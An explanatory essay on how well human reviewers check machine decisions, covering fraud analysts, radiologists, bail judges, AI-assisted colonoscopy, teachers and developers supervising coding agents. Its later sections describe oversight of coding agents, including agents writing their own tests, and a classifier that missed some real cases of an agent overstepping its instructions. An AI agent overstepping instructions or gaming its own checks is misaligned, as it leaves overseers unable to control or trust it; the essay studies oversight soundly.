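|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 128 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 73 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 193 | 18 |

A rejects more files than B and accepts fewer frauds. C rejects 65 more files than A but accepts twice as many frauds, which a difference in threshold alone could not explain.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) looked for this pattern in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using chest X-rays from American veterans' hospitals, where patients are assigned to radiologists more or less at random. The economists counted a case of pneumonia as missed if the patient went home without a diagnosis but received one soon afterwards. Like analyst C, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. In the model the economists fitted to the data, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis.

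The less skilled radiologists also tended to have lower thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia. That is sensible if missing a pneumonia does more harm than treating a healthy patient, because a doctor who is unsure what a scan shows should then err on the side of treatment. Requiring everyone to diagnose at the same rate would remove this caution without making anyone better at reading scans. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that improving skill would do more good than uniform guidelines. The 39% depends on their model, though, because hospitals never observe S directly and learn of a missed pneumonia only if the patient comes back.

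### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid having to estimate skill and threshold together by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. A judge who overrules the algorithm only because of a general preference for leniency will do exactly as well as the algorithm at that release rate, while one who disagrees about which defendants are risky will do better or worse.

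The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

On average, these overrides made decisions worse. Misconduct by released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

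The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants involved looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also less consistent. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

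*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, calls the evidence on what the better judges do differently suggestive, because the sample is only 62 judges. Ten per cent of that is about six people. Angelova and her co-authors estimated the ten per cent from a fitted distribution of skill, because their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the six. A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would therefore not know whom to choose. The setting may also understate what people can add, since the judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

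### Does seniority protect against error?

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The pneumonia study also found no significant difference in accuracy by experience, and its junior clinicians did slightly better than its consultants. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) write in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* that hospitals still tend to infer expertise from rank because accuracy is hard to measure.

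At the Shanghai hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior radiologists check every emergency report by the 14 junior ones. Over the study period, the seniors corrected 8% of one junior's reports and 55% of another's. The paper concludes that experience matters, since the correction rate was 31% at 13 years of experience and 22% to 23% at four years or fewer. It attributes the difference to the national training programme, which it says gives younger doctors more standardised habits. But the 31% is the rate of a single radiologist, who had 134 of 427 reports corrected, so it shows very little about the effect of 13 years in the job and can't test the training explanation.

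*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) compared 506 X-ray reports by specialists with 500 by residents (doctors still in training). Specialists missed findings in 5.7% of their reports and residents in 7.6%, and the overall difference in errors was not statistically significant. However, the 95% interval for the difference in missed findings runs from about 1 percentage point in the residents' favour to 5 in the specialists' favour, so the study can't show that the two groups are equally good.

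The specialists also had harder cases, since a larger share of their X-rays had subtle abnormalities. They missed 33% of subtle abnormalities and 5% of obvious ones, while residents missed 51% and 8%. If a quarter of each group's abnormal X-rays had been subtle, as was the case overall, the specialists would have missed about 12% of abnormalities and the residents about 19%. The differences between the groups on subtle and on obvious abnormalities weren't significant either, but they fit earlier work. In one CT experiment that Waite and colleagues describe, experienced readers were better at finding faint lesions, but all readers found conspicuous ones about equally well.

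Practice at the exact task may matter more than rank. In *Exploring the diagnostic value of ultrasound radiomics for neonatal respiratory distress syndrome*, doctors with more than five years of experience in newborn lung ultrasound had a sensitivity of 99%, compared with 81% for doctors with three to five years. Even experienced doctors can differ widely. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, four such doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 19%, 21%, 41% and 46% of their patients. Some of that gap may come from differences between the patients, since this was a retrospective study of routine practice.

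### Do experts cope better with heavy workloads?

Small studies suggest that expertise reduces the effects of tiredness. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which residents found fewer lung nodules after a day of reading scans, while the accuracy of fully qualified radiologists did not change. In another, radiologists looked for fractures after a night shift. They were less accurate and took longer, but residents slowed down more.

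The fracture reports point the same way, though only faintly. The original tables had sensitivity and specificity the wrong way round, because the statistics software treated a normal X-ray as the disease. The corrected tables, from Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2024), in *Correction*, give these sensitivities:

| | Day | Evening and night |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 89% | 85% |
| Residents | 91% | 83% |

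The residents' sensitivity fell by 8 points and the specialists' by 4. Judging by the published intervals, the margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 13 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

All of these comparisons concern time of day or hours worked. None varied the number of cases, the kind of workload with the best evidence of harm. The Shanghai study recorded both pace and corrections but, to protect privacy, did not link pace to individual radiologists.

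| Part of the shift | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 08:00 to 11:00 | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day, 11:00 to 16:00 | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, 20:00 to 02:00 | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, 02:00 to 08:00 | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Pace explains little of the difference in correction rates. The first parts of the day and night shifts were equally busy, yet their correction rates differed by six points. After 02:00 the pace fell by two-thirds, but the correction rate fell by only four points. It is not known whether skilled reviewers can safely take on longer queues than weaker ones, and a manager who assumes they can may give the best reviewers so much work that their accuracy falls to average.

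### Losing skill when a machine does the work

People may also lose skill when a machine takes over the part of a job that kept them in practice. In late 2021, four Polish centres began routinely using AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after the change. The share of patients found to have an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (HMP Global Learning Network). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

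A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the centres, such as busier lists or different reasons for referral. Critics also disputed what the fall means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part for them. They consider this harmful only if the hospital lets the unaided skill lapse, and recommend regular practice without the AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried, citing an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps.

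Budzyń and two co-authors replied to their critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. They also raised the possibility that doctors in the comparison groups of AI trials have already lost skill through using AI elsewhere, which would make the trials exaggerate how much AI helps.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The odds ratio comparing the period after AI with the period before was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the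 trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and then to 36.3% without it. The higher final rate is weak evidence that they learned from the AI, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's average. When Pedersen and colleagues compared each doctor with their own earlier record, almost no gain remained (odds ratio 1.03). An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes a more hopeful view based on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues.

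The evidence is too limited to show whether reviewers usually lose skill, or how quickly. But it does give organisations reason to measure reviewers' accuracy repeatedly, sometimes with the machine's answer hidden.

### Seeded cases

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to plant cases with known answers in the normal queue. At airports, software inserts the X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reacts. A bank can do the same with old files. It can plant files of honest customers whom the model wrongly flagged and measure how often an analyst catches the mistake. Known frauds that the model flagged correctly show how often the analyst wrongly overrides it. The planted files must look like ordinary alerts, and the software must withdraw them before a decision affects a real customer.

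Good seeds are hard to find. The bank mainly learns that a flagged customer was honest when an analyst approves the account and nothing goes wrong. An analyst has already judged these files correctly, so they are probably easier than average, and the measured catch rate will be too high. Seeds can also change analysts' behaviour. Planting 20 frauds among 553 alerts raises the number of frauds by a third, and analysts who come to expect more fraud may call a case fraud on weaker evidence.

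The larger problem is chance. The table uses exact 95% intervals to show how far an analyst's true catch rate could plausibly be from the measured one if the analyst sees 20 seeded machine errors in a month.

| Errors caught, out of 20 | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 17 | 85% | 62% to 97% |
| 19 | 95% | 75% to almost 100% |

An analyst who catches 17 of 20 errors could be missing anywhere from one error in 30 to more than one in three. If two analysts both have a true catch rate of 85%, their scores will differ by at least 15 points about a quarter of the time. Among ten such analysts, the gap between the best and worst scores will typically be about 25 points. A manager who ranked them and retrained the bottom two would be responding to chance, and would probably see both improve the next month regardless of the training.

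Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way takes about 200 seeds per analyst. At seven minutes a file, that is 23 hours, or a third of the time the bank spends on a month of real alerts. Giving ten analysts 20 seeds each would measure the team's average about as precisely. To measure individuals, the bank could pool each analyst's results over most of a year, provided the analyst's skill doesn't change in that time.

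### Blind re-review

A second method is to have experts redo a random sample of real cases. Huhtanen and colleagues had two radiologists, with 20 and 25 years of experience, read all 1,006 X-rays without seeing the original report or knowing whether a specialist or a resident had written it. The two agreed on an answer for each X-ray, and the team counted any report that differed from it as an error. This method avoids artificial cases, but it requires at least two expert readings for every original one.

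In Shanghai the seniors saw the junior's report before correcting it, so the correction rate depends on both people. The rate fell in the second half of both shifts. The juniors may have improved as they settled in, or the seniors may have become less thorough, and the authors acknowledge they can't rule out the second explanation. Judging juniors by correction rates would therefore favour those whose work went to a tired or lenient senior.

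Experts who check cases blind also make mistakes, and these can be counted as the reviewer's errors. Suppose a reviewer and an expert are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of cases, so the reviewer will seem to make almost twice as many errors as they really do. If both tend to miss the same faint fractures, those shared errors go uncounted, and the reviewer can seem more accurate than they are.

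### Scoring decisions against what happened later

Later events often show whether a reviewer's decision was right, as when a fraudster empties an account or a defendant fails to appear in court. Scoring old decisions against such outcomes costs little and needs no experts, but the outcomes are usually visible only for people the reviewer approved.

Analyst A accepts 425 of the 553 alerts, and the bank later discovers that nine of those were frauds. It never learns which of the 128 rejected applicants were fraudsters, because they have no accounts. In fact, 49 were fraudsters and 79 were honest. If the bank assumes that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones, it will expect only about three frauds among the 128 and conclude that A turns away honest people almost at random. If it assumes that every rejected applicant was a fraudster, it will conclude that A never rejected an honest one.

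Missing outcomes also distort comparisons with a machine. Suppose the bank wants to know how the model would have done alone. The model would have accepted 400 files, of which 20 (5%) are frauds. A skilled analyst rejected 40 of the 400, including 15 of the frauds. The bank has outcomes only for the other 360, which include five frauds, so it estimates the model's fraud rate at 1.4% instead of 5%. The analyst's skill makes the model look better than it is, and a more skilled analyst would increase this bias.

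The result for the bail judges could have depended on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is unknown. When Angelova and colleagues assumed only that either none or all of these defendants would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They estimated this using the near-random assignment of judges. Among defendants below a given risk score, each judge sees a similar mix, but some judges release more than others. If misconduct among those released is 12% for judges who release 80% of the group and 14% for judges who release 90%, extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%. This is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group. Repeating this at different risk scores gives a fair benchmark for each judge's release rate. The estimate is most reliable when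 some judges already release nearly everyone, because the trend then needs little extending.

This method requires many reviewers and random assignment. A bank with three analysts could instead accept a small random sample of the applications it would normally reject, perhaps with low spending limits, and track which applicants commit fraud. The bank could then estimate how many honest applicants it turns away, though it would have to let in some fraudsters to do so.

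### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Sometimes the correct answer is never known, as when moderators decide whether a post is hateful. If several people judge the same cases, how often they disagree can still show who is more accurate. Suppose analysts A, B and C judge the same files. A and B agree on 86%, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 66%. C is probably the least accurate, because C disagrees with both of the others more often than they disagree with each other.

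With two further assumptions, these figures yield exact accuracies. Assume that the analysts' errors are independent and that each analyst is equally accurate on frauds and honest files. Let a be A's accuracy, and let m be twice an agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32 for the three pairs. Then:

- (2a − 1)² = m(AB) × m(AC) / m(BC) = 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81

If A does better than chance, a is 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 70% for C, without looking up any right answers.

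Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method, which they applied to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. It allows any number of reviewers and categories, and gives each reviewer separate error rates for each kind of case. The algorithm works in a loop:

1. Guess the answer to each case by majority vote.
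2. Treat those guesses as the truth and work out how often each reviewer gives each answer to each kind of case.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every case, so that more accurate reviewers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each case by its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half the files are fraudulent, and A calls a file fraudulent while B and C call it honest. A majority vote would classify the file as honest. With the accuracies above, the odds of fraud are (0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90) × (0.30/0.70), or about 0.9 to 1. The file is almost as likely to be fraudulent as honest, so it probably deserves another review.

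The method needs more than one analyst to review the same files, ideally at least three for many of them, which a stretched team will struggle to provide. It also depends heavily on analysts making errors independently. If B and C learned the same wrong rule from the same trainer, they will often agree against A, and the algorithm may rate A as the least accurate. Seeing the model's score before deciding can also lead analysts to the same mistake, and the algorithm will then count their agreement as accuracy.

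## What happens when a busy reviewer is shown the machine's answer?

A reviewer who sees the model's answer before judging a case tends to repeat the model's mistakes. In experiments, doctors, teachers and programmers let many machine errors through, including some they would have avoided working alone. Whether a heavier workload makes this worse is much less certain, because almost every experiment kept the workload fixed.

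### Why checking differs from answering

An analyst who opens an application already marked "reject" can just look for a reason to agree, and most files contain one, whereas an analyst who sees no verdict has to look for evidence before deciding. The verdict also acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. Both effects contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

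Agreeing also takes less effort than dissenting. The analyst can accept a verdict with one click, but overturning it may mean writing a justification and taking the blame if the customer turns out to be a fraudster. A full check is worth making only if:

- p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm that revealing the error would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

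The value of p depends on which cases people review. The model is wrong about most of the bank's alerts, so checking them is clearly worthwhile. It is wrong about only one in 225 of its automatic acceptances, so a full check of those is much harder to justify.

Reviewers check even less closely after a long run of correct answers, which is reasonable up to a point. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an error next time at 1/(n + 2) for someone who has seen n correct answers and no errors. That is 10% after eight correct answers and 1% after 98. But the rule assumes that the person knows the answers were correct. A reviewer who has stopped checking counts every error they accept as another correct answer, so their trust can keep growing while the machine gets worse.

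A heavier workload should mainly raise c, because time spent on one case is taken from the others. It may also strengthen anchoring, since moving away from an anchor takes thought. A reviewer working through a faster queue also sees a long run of correct answers sooner, even though the workload doesn't make errors rarer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, whose accounts fit this. Some said they checked less when they were in a hurry, and one said that when really busy they might not notice they were checking less. But none of the experiments with doctors, teachers and programmers described below varied the number of cases or the time allowed for each. The closest is a test by the AI company Anthropic, which compared how many dangerous commands people caught early and late in a session.

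### Doctors and a failing machine

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had edited its advice to be correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the pictures on the screen also came from different recordings than the sounds, as a further sign that something was wrong.

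Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have given 50%. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors.

They did better than the AI alone once it began to fail, but worse in the first block, where it was right nine times out of ten. They scored only 81% in that block, so they must have overturned about a tenth of its correct answers, even if they never caught its one error. At the end, the same people accepted its wrong answers.

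Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, but sooner.

Tiredness or harder sounds can't easily explain these results. Half the participants classified each sound both before and after seeing the advice, and their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. From the second block on, these first answers were also more accurate than participants' answers with the AI.

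### Does it help to judge first?

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected the 24 participants who judged first to catch more errors than the 24 who saw the machine's answer first.

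In the last block, those who judged first had an accuracy of 52%, compared with 65% for the others. Based on the spread of scores, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. This is good evidence against a large benefit in this setting, but only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

Because their first answers had held up, the participants who judged first must have changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Given what the researchers had told them, that was not foolish. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one in the right are:

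- (0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 to 1

A doctor who believes the 96% should give way. The mistake was to go on believing it, because disagreements become much more frequent as the AI fails. For the same doctor, the expected numbers are:

| AI's true accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten sounds |
|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

A doctor who disagreed with the machine on four cases out of ten might blame bad luck or a lack of skill. A hospital that recorded the first answers of 24 doctors would see the disagreement rate double and could investigate. Having doctors judge each case before seeing the machine's answer may therefore be more useful for monitoring the machine than for correcting individual answers. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect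 the machine's failures. But judging first adds a decision to every case, and an overloaded department may not have time for it.

The experiment has other limits. The AI failed quickly and completely, always in the same order, and participants heard only a recording, with no patient to examine. Real failures may be subtler or come and go. Judging first might work better with other tasks, or after training that prepares reviewers for machine failures.

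### When only the label changes

People also anchor on advice from other people, so an experiment has to separate the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of being told that a machine gave it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) does this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system.

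The mark was always wrong by three points. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient one. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
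|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties raised it to 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), the basis for the headline figure of 22%. When marks were too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but the interval runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away, so it includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

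The distances in the first column matter more than the label. Even when teachers believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were on average nearly half as far from the fair mark as the harsh one was. Anchoring probably explains much of that, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so its share is unknown.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. That explanation is doubtful because teachers in both versions rated the human marker's ability higher than the AI's, and gave these ratings only after choosing a mark. The researchers did not test time pressure or fatigue, which they think could make people either rely more on the machine or judge more independently.

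### Reviewers who trust the machine too little

Reviewers can give the machine's answer too little weight as well as too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a machine err. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

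The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both start from even odds of pneumonia and each arrive at 3 to 1. The combined odds would be 9 to 1 if they relied on separate evidence, but still about 3 to 1 if both relied on the same shadow on the X-ray. A reviewer can therefore give the AI's prediction too little weight when it reflects new evidence, and too much when it reflects only what the reviewer has already seen.

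Reviewers may also discount a machine's answer and still work less hard because of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions but put in less effort when the AI was confident. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not solve the problem of reduced effort, because a reviewer who doubts the machine's answer but hasn't read the file has no better basis for a decision.

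### Programmers and their agents

People who supervise software agents have to check more than a single verdict. A coding agent plans a change, edits files and runs commands, and may produce more code than anyone can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software (2026)* cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. To read all of that in a 40-hour week, a reviewer would have to read four to eight lines a minute and do nothing else.

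Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they cope. Most supervision took place before the agent started, when developers set limits and agreed a plan with it, or after it finished. They rarely watched an agent at work. Some read every line of code that would join an important system, but several relied on shortcuts:

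- They assumed that an agent with a good plan had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library themselves.

Each shortcut saves time but fails in a predictable way. Tests reveal only the errors someone thought to test for, and an agent may write those tests itself. One developer gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more if they agreed, but agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

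Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, so others may supervise differently. But the worry about missed errors is common. Among 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig (2026)*, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people miss such bugs. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and had a coding agent write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the checks that participants had to run, and in two it passed them despite containing an error. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

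Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet most had tried to check it:

| How far participants got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
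| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted test. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program failed to subtract refunds from a bill. Rerunning an example without a refund would never reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately. In five cases, participants produced a result that revealed the error but didn't recognize what it meant.

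Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. Participants spent longer on tasks where they found the error (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but that time includes fixing it, so the gap doesn't show that slower reviewers find more errors.

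Participants completed two rounds of three tasks and saw how their first-round solutions had performed before starting the second. The share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and the study had no group without feedback to separate the two effects.

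Seeing an obvious failure may also make reviewers more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it only hints that a single success is enough to restore trust.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

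The approval rate alone doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If three requests in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, but so will a reviewer who refuses three in a hundred at random and lets nearly every dangerous command through. The rise from 93% is also ambiguous, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands or users may have paid less attention.

The approval rate also excludes actions that users let the agent take without asking. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions and give it more freedom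 as they gain experience. If users exempt mostly routine commands, the remaining requests are riskier than average, which makes approving 97% of them more worrying.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they do refuse proposals when they have a reason to read them. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it, so this rate doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

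To show that reviewers are careless, one needs to know how often they approve requests they should refuse and how often they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic measured the first rate by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

Ordinary users refuse 3% of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at about the same rate, their skill (d′) was roughly 0.8 and their threshold (c) about 1.5, compared with 2 and 0 for the bank's skilled analyst. By this rough estimate, the testers had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but not much, and they needed a lot of evidence before refusing anything.

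Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the closest these studies come to measuring the effect of workload, and it is consistent with the idea that a long run of harmless requests makes reviewers less careful. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the quickest to click "approve" from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

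The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own database.

Anthropic's automated classifier, which can approve or block commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%). To complement the classifier, the testers would have needed to do well on the commands it missed, but they refused only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

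Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default in its product. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

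### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

The time a reviewer spends on each case can be more informative than the approval rate, because it limits how much they can have read. In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit a batch of 50.

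Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx uses simple sorting technology to match codes, involves no AI, and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. Although a refusal can leave the patient with the bill, Cigna said the review never denies anyone care because it takes place after treatment.

Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that they were entitled to a proper medical review. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage a court considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling did not settle whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

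The answer depends partly on what the doctors were supposed to decide. A second is long enough to confirm that two codes don't match, which the software had already done, but not to open a patient's file and judge whether a test was medically necessary.

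## When does sending more cases to people make decisions worse?

Sending more cases to people makes decisions worse if reviewers overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. This happens easily when the machine is rarely wrong. Extra cases can also overload reviewers, so that they miss errors they would have caught with fewer cases. The size of this effect depends on how steeply reviewers' accuracy falls as workload rises, which nobody has measured well.

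### The break-even rule

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer with catch rate c checks them and overturns a share f of the correct ones. Per decision, review removes e × c errors and adds (1 − e) × f new ones. If both kinds of error do equal harm, review helps only if:

- e × c > (1 − e) × f

Even a good reviewer can make decisions worse if the machine is wrong only 1% of the time. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the machine's errors (c) and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions (f). In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects nine of the machine's ten errors but overturns about 20 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises from 10 to about 21. Review reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above f / (c + f), which is about 2.2% for this reviewer.

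*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed choosing between a person and an automatic detector by comparing the expected costs of their misses and false alarms. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) makes the related point that, when AI agents revise their own answers, even a score that flags errors perfectly is useless if the agent replaces each wrong answer with another wrong one.

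The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Let L be the harm that correcting a machine error prevents, M the harm of a wrong override and k the cost of the reviewer's time. Review is then worthwhile if:

- e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × M + k

When the machine errs in 1% of cases, human review reduces overall harm only if a machine error does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a wrong override, ignoring the reviewer's time.

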